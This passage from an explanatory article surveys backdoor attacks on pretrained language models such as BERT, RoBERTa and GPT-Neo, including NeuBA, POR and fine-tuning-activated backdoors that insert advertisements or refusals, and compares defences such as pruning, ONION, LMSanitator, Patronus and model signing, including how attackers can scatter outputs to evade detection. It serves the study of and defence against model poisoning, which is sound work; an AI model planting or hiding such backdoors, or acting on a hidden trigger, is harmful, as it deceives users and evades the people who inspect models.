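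BadPre, which Kangjie Chen and colleagues published in 2021, trains the model to fill in wrong words when a trigger is present, without using target vectors. This degrades the output representation and makes the user's system err, but the attacker has little control over which error it makes. BToP, from Lei Xu and colleagues in 2022, is closer to NeuBA and shares an author with it, Zhiyuan Liu. It targets users who turn a task into a fill-in-the-blank question, so it ties the trigger to the model's output at the blank.

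### Generative models and backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

The NeuBA researchers tested only classifiers and recommended studying chatbots next. Zhao and colleagues then planted NeuBA in GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters, but they fine-tuned it as a classifier. The ASR was between 93.7% and 95.8% on three tasks and 51.2% on Enron. For their backdoored BERT, it was only 23.8% to 34.8% on the same four tasks, so NeuBA isn't limited to small, older models. The comparison with a clean GPT-Neo is less trustworthy because the eight figures for that model are identical to those for a clean BERT elsewhere in the paper, which is probably a copying mistake.

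An attacker can train a model that writes text directly for a particular behaviour, without having to wait and see which label a vector will get. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025), Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues do this with behaviours such as inserting unwanted advertisements or refusing requests. Their attack, FAB, simulates a user's fine-tuning while it poisons the model. The published model behaves normally until the user's own fine-tuning brings out the unwanted behaviour.

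A backdoor that only fine-tuning activates reverses the problem that NeuBA tries to solve. A NeuBA model already produces its target vectors when it is published, and the attacker hopes that fine-tuning will not change them. Anyone who finds the trigger can see the effect before using the model. If the backdoor is inactive until fine-tuning, an inspector has much less to find in the published copy.

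Jin and colleagues developed an attack of this type for image models. They choose a faint pattern as the trigger by testing it on several simulated fine-tuned models. They then train the network on both the expected task and the backdoor, and finally train it to suppress its response to the trigger. With ResNet-50 and the aerial photographs, the ASR was 0.01% in the published model and 87.1% after the user had fine-tuned every layer on clean data. Their mathematical analysis gives conditions under which a backdoor that works in the simulation will also work for the user, but they say it does not explain why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

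The drawback is that Jin and colleagues' attacker, much like those before NeuBA, must anticipate the kind of task and the target class and have sample images for both. The attack still worked when the user's aerial photographs came from a different collection than the attacker's. It failed when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Although both sets had the same ten classes, the trigger changed only 0.04% of the answers to the attacker's chosen digit.

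## Detecting and removing the backdoor

Once users download the model, only they can change its weights. The first defences tried against NeuBA use this control to damage the backdoor without finding it.

### Resetting, distilling and pruning the weights

Re-initialisation replaces some of the pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning. NeuBA trains the model's final output, so the layers closest to that output are the obvious ones to replace, while the lower layers keep the general knowledge that the user needs. In BERT, the last step is the pooler, a small layer that turns the last main layer's vector for the special marker into the output representation. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* gives these ASRs for BERT, in per cent, with the labels named as in its later version:

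| Part reset | SST-2: positive / negative | OLID: offensive / not offensive | Enron: spam / not spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0 / 93.0 | 99.9 / 91.9 | 99.2 / 92.5 |
| Last layer | 93.7 / 84.6 | 88.0 / 92.4 | 97.2 / 89.8 |
| Pooler | 58.0 / 7.2 | 26.6 / 75.9 | 26.7 / 1.9 |
| Pooler and last layer | 56.0 / 7.8 | 26.4 / 93.1 | 17.6 / 2.5 |

Clean performance never fell by more than half a point. The NeuBA researchers first concluded that re-initialisation "cannot resist" the attack, but in a later version of the paper they concluded from the same BERT figures that it works in some cases, which is the fairer reading. Resetting the pooler almost eliminates the attack's success for a spammer who needs the "not spam" label, but even resetting both parts doesn't reduce it for somebody who wants abusive tweets to pass as inoffensive.

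The researchers first said the backdoor was in the bottom layers. They suspected that residual connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, let the network learn the simple link between trigger and vector early on. In the later version, they say BERT's backdoor is in the top layers, which fits the pooler results better. The pooler holds only about half a per cent of BERT's weights. If the layers below it produced the same vector for every text with a given trigger, a new pooler would give those texts identical outputs, and the ASR for at least one label should stay near 100%. On SST-2 and Enron neither label's ASR did, so the backdoor probably depended partly on the pooler's original weights. Image networks may be different. When the researchers reset the last layers of ResNet and DenseNet, clean accuracy dropped sharply but the ASR stayed at 100%.

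Distillation trains one network to imitate another. The first version of the paper suggested that users could train their own network to copy the downloaded model's outputs on clean data, then discard the suspect weights. The later version tested neural attention distillation, which keeps those weights. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data to serve as a teacher, then trains the original on the same data, with a penalty whenever its inner layers concentrate on different parts of the input than the teacher's do. This method is weak against NeuBA because, if the clean data contain no triggers, training doesn't directly correct either network's response to them. The paper's abstract describes pruning, not distillation, as the promising direction.

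Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning in 2018. The defender runs clean data through the model, records how active each neuron is, removes the least active ones and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. If the backdoor depends on neurons that clean inputs barely activate, this should remove it. On SST-2, fine-pruning cut BERT's two ASRs from 100.0% and 93.0% to 8.7% and 12.5%, and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. On VGG-16, however, the ASR for one of the two waste classes was still 82.1%.

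Later tests also found that pruning works unevenly. Zhao and colleagues reduced NeuBA's ASR on SST-2 from 75.9% to 14.6% by pruning, but its ASR on OLID was still 55.5%. Pruning left POR's ASR on SST-2 at 48% to 60%, depending on the target vectors. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of removing BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how strongly words influence one another. The backdoors responded to a sentence structure or a writing style instead of a particular word. After pruning, the models still classified 28% to 38% of negative sentences as positive. The attackers knew the user's data, so the result is weak evidence about NeuBA, but it is a reason not to assume that pruning works against backdoors in general.

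### Filtering the inputs

NeuBA's triggers must be rare to survive fine-tuning, and their rarity makes them conspicuous. The first version of *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* therefore suggested deleting uncommon words from texts before the model reads them. For images, it suggested cropping, rotating or blurring several copies of each image and averaging the model's predictions for them, since a small patch might not survive these changes.

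ONION, a 2021 method that shares three authors with NeuBA, is a more careful version of the word filter. It uses a second language model, GPT-2, to measure a text's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard for the model to predict. ONION then measures the perplexity again with each word removed in turn. If removing a word lowers the perplexity a lot, the word was probably out of place, and ONION deletes it. For example, the symbol in "The plot ≈ never gets going" is easy to detect this way.

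The filter also deletes informative words. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ONION lowered NeuBA's ASR on SST-2 from 75.9% to 45.0%, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.1%. SST-2 sentences are short, so losing one informative word can change the label. On Enron's long emails, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, and ASR fell from 31.5% to 11.0%. An attacker can also choose a trigger that reads naturally, like the "Don Quixote" that Shen and colleagues used, which leaves a perplexity filter little signal to detect.

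### LMSanitator: searching for target vectors

Before LMSanitator, researchers often looked for backdoors by trigger inversion, a search for a piece of input that pushes every text towards one label. This is hard with text because gradient search relies on small adjustments, and words are discrete. Wei and colleagues ran PICCOLO, a leading trigger-inversion method, 20 times on each of 12 models that they had backdoored with POR. Only eight of the 240 runs converged, and none found a real trigger.

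Their own method, LMSanitator, searches for the target vectors instead. It relies on what a planted trigger does to output representations, which is to move them far from where they were and close to one another. The defender freezes the suspect model f and inserts a short series of adjustable vectors p into ordinary sentences, at the point where the model has already converted words into vectors. In simplified form, the search looks for the p that minimises

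$$L(p) = -\,d\big(f(x \oplus p),\, f(x)\big) + S(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(p)$$

The first term rewards a large distance between the outputs with and without p. S(p) is low when different sentences give similar outputs, and R(p) is high when the output is close to a vector the search has already found. The search is easier because p can change gradually and doesn't have to correspond to a real word. It only has to trigger the backdoor, which makes the model output the target vector.

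Even so, a single search often fails, so LMSanitator repeats the search from many starting values of p. It discards any result where p lies outside the range of real word vectors or the outputs still vary too much between sentences. If any results remain, it reports a backdoor. The defender needs only about 2,000 clean sentences and no knowledge of the trigger or the task.

LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of them clean. NeuBA was harder to detect than POR. LMSanitator missed 18 of 120 NeuBA models, 11 of them versions of RoBERTa-large, but only two of 120 POR models. In the same group of tests, it wrongly flagged 24 of 240 clean models. On the two checkpoints that the NeuBA researchers had published, it found 11 of the 12 planted vectors after 1,000 search rounds, all six in RoBERTa and five of the six in BERT. One vector is enough to reject a model, so LMSanitator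 would have rejected both.

A user who wants to keep a poisoned model can monitor its outputs. LMSanitator records the signs (plus or minus) of the values in each target vector it has found and compares them with the signs in every new output. If more than 80% agree, it treats the input as containing a trigger. For an output of 768 values, that means at least 615 matches, whereas a random pattern would match about 384. LMSanitator then deletes words from the input, first one at a time and then in longer runs, until the output no longer matches, and classifies the remaining text.

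The monitor works only if the outputs stay close to the vectors found earlier, so Wei and colleagues designed it for users who freeze the pretrained model. With a frozen RoBERTa-base, NeuBA's ASR on six tasks was between 47% and 100% without the defence and between 0.6% and 14.3% with it. The defence was less effective on BERT-base, where the ASR was still 37.1% on Yelp reviews and 23.9% on news topics. Wei and colleagues suspect that NeuBA also sends some clean sentences to a target vector, which would interfere with the monitor. Their figures somewhat overstate the defence's effectiveness because they gave the monitor any planted vectors that the search had missed. A real defender would not have those vectors, and the attacker tries every trigger, including the ones that produce them.

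Attackers who know about LMSanitator can try to evade it by training the model to scatter its outputs for texts with the same trigger. Wei and colleagues tested this on POR in RoBERTa-base and found that evading detection weakened the backdoor. At one setting, the detection rate dropped from 100% to 3%, but a trigger then produced its intended label only 18% of the time, compared with 99% under the weakest scattering. Clean accuracy also fell from 92% to 88%.

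### Patronus: searching for triggers

Zhao and colleagues object that fine-tuning shifts the output representations. This applies to LMSanitator's monitoring, which Wei and colleagues had already restricted to frozen models, but not to its initial search, which examines the model before anyone fine-tunes it. A user who fine-tunes every weight, as most BERT users do, can still use LMSanitator to decide whether to discard a model.

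Patronus, Zhao and colleagues' method, goes back to searching for triggers, since the words themselves stay the same however the weights move. It starts with eight random words and inserts each into a set of clean texts. Its loss L is low when texts with the same inserted word have similar output representations, while texts with different words, or none, have dissimilar ones. To get around the gaps between words, Patronus estimates the effect of every possible replacement from a single gradient:

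$$\tilde{t} = \arg\min_{w}\; (e_w - e_t)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_t} L$$

Here e_t is the word vector of the current candidate t, and e_w is the word vector of a possible replacement w. The product estimates how much L would change if w replaced t, so the search can rank the whole vocabulary and test only the best few words. The search repeats this over several rounds and excludes triggers it has already found.

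Each surviving candidate word has to pass two checks. The model's outputs for a text with and without the word must have a cosine similarity below 0.4, and its outputs for different texts containing the word must have a similarity above 0.9 to each other. In one model backdoored with POR, the planted trigger "ak" scored about 0 and 1.00. The search also proposed "housemates", which scored 0.93 and 0.72 and failed both checks.

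Patronus detected all but one of 436 backdoored models and raised no alarm on 15 clean ones. However, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 18% would still raise no alarm on 15 clean models about one time in 20. Patronus has two search modes, one for the word fragments that a model uses internally and one for whole words. When the mode did not match the planted triggers, Patronus missed every POR model and one of four NeuBA models, so a careful user would run both modes.

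With NeuBA, five rounds found every planted fragment and 86.3% of the whole words, while LMSanitator found 90.5% of the fragments and 75.8% of the words. The comparison is unfair to LMSanitator because Zhao and colleagues rebuilt it to search for words, which removes the original's main advantage.

Once Patronus has a list of triggers, the user can block inputs that contain them or retrain the model. In adversarial fine-tuning, the user adds copies of the training examples with the triggers inserted and the correct labels kept. The model then has to learn that the triggers mean nothing. The other option, adversarial pretraining, repairs the model before the user gives it a task, by minimising

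$$d\big(f(x \oplus t),\, f(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f(x),\, f_0(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the output for a text with a trigger back to the output for the same text without it. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the outputs for clean text close to those of f₀, a frozen copy of the model. This training is nearly the reverse of POR's. For BERT, it took three passes through the data, at about five and a half minutes each, on NVIDIA H800 GPUs.

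About half of the words that Patronus flagged in poisoned models were not planted triggers. They produced similar outputs anyway, probably because planting several triggers at once creates accidental ones. Similarly, some of the extra vectors that Wei and colleagues found were combinations of planted ones. Retraining on these words does no obvious harm and may remove accidental triggers that the attacker never noticed.

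### How the defences compare

Zhao and colleagues tested seven defences on the same backdoored BERT. The table gives NeuBA's ASR on two tasks and the clean accuracy on SST-2, all as percentages.

| Defence | ASR, SST-2 | ASR, OLID | Accuracy, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 87.9 | 91.9 |
| X-GRAAD | 57.5 | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| BTU | 47.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| ONION | 45.0 | 53.5 | 79.1 |
| Re-initialisation | 39.7 | 96.7 | 91.2 |
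| Fine-pruning | 14.6 | 55.5 | 91.3 |
| RECIPE | 14.0 | 53.2 | 90.8 |
| Patronus, adversarial fine-tuning | 10.1 | 34.5 | 91.9 |
| Patronus, adversarial pretraining | 8.1 | 41.3 | 91.9 |
| Clean model, no defence | 8.0 | 30.9 | 92.7 |

Measured against the clean model, Patronus removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect on SST-2 and most of it on OLID. Re-initialisation failed on OLID, as it had for one label in the original tests. RECIPE, a 2023 method that continues pretraining on a small amount of unrelated text while shrinking the weights, did about as well as pruning. Zhao and colleagues were testing their own defence, Patronus, but its lead over most of the others is too large for small differences in tuning to explain.

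*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) presents BTU, one of the weaker methods. BTU first trains only the word vectors, then looks for words whose vectors have taken unusual values and neutralises them. It did well against four other attacks, but it is poorly suited to NeuBA because the user's data rarely contain the triggers, so training is unlikely to change their vectors much.

In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) propose X-GRAAD, which checks each input as it arrives. It scores every word by multiplying how much attention the word receives from the other words by how strongly it affects the predicted label. If the highest score in a text is unusual compared with those of clean texts, X-GRAAD changes a character or two in that word to try to stop it from triggering the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues found that X-GRAAD cut NeuBA's ASR on Enron from 31.5% to 5.7% but raised it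 on OLID.

Some of the comparison's figures are unreliable. RECIPE and BTU each have the same results against NeuBA as against one form of POR, to two decimal places, on five of the nine tasks, including Enron but not SST-2 or OLID. This is probably a copying mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also tried Patronus on their GPT-Neo classifier. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced NeuBA's ASR to 8.5% on abusive tweets, 3.2% on news topics, 4.8% on Yelp and 0.4% on Enron. Adversarial pretraining was about as effective, and the two similarity thresholds from BERT still separated triggers from ordinary words 95.3% of the time. GPT-Neo is far smaller than the open models companies download in 2026, and these tests did not cover generated text.

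Many users do not need to repair a backdoored model. Someone who finds a backdoor in a copy of BERT can delete that copy and download Google's original. Retraining makes sense mainly when the poisoned model has something no clean model offers, such as specialised medical knowledge.

### Signatures and repository scans

To download the original model safely, users need a way to recognise it. The NeuBA researchers proposed that trusted sources publish pretrained models with digital signatures. To sign a model, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of the weights file and signs it with a private key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The user computes the fingerprint of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature with the publisher's public key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing and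 verifying machine-learning models.

A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It would expose the false mirror that Kurita and colleagues imagined, where an attacker passes off tampered weights as Google's. It does not protect against an attacker who uploads a poisoned "spam-optimised" BERT under their own name, because they can sign the file themselves. The original signature also doesn't cover legitimate changes to the model. If someone fine-tunes a signed model and shares the result, the new file needs a new signature, and the user has to trust that person too.

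Repository scans could fill part of this gap, but only if they examine how a model behaves. Hugging Face scans weights files for malicious code, and this scan flags nothing in the published NeuBA checkpoint for RoBERTa.

A repository could run a search like LMSanitator or Patronus on every upload. The faster version of Patronus took 1.85 hours to search 30 models for NeuBA triggers, or just under four minutes each. Hugging Face had roughly 60,000 models of all kinds when Wei and colleagues wrote. Searching that many models of similar size to the 30 tested would take about 3,700 hours on the same equipment, which is expensive but possible for a large company. False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. If a scan wrongly flagged one clean model in ten, as LMSanitator did in the tests that included NeuBA, the repository would have to investigate thousands of clean uploads.

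Such a scan would also be unlikely to find a backdoor that stays inactive until fine-tuning, like the one Jin and colleagues built for image models.
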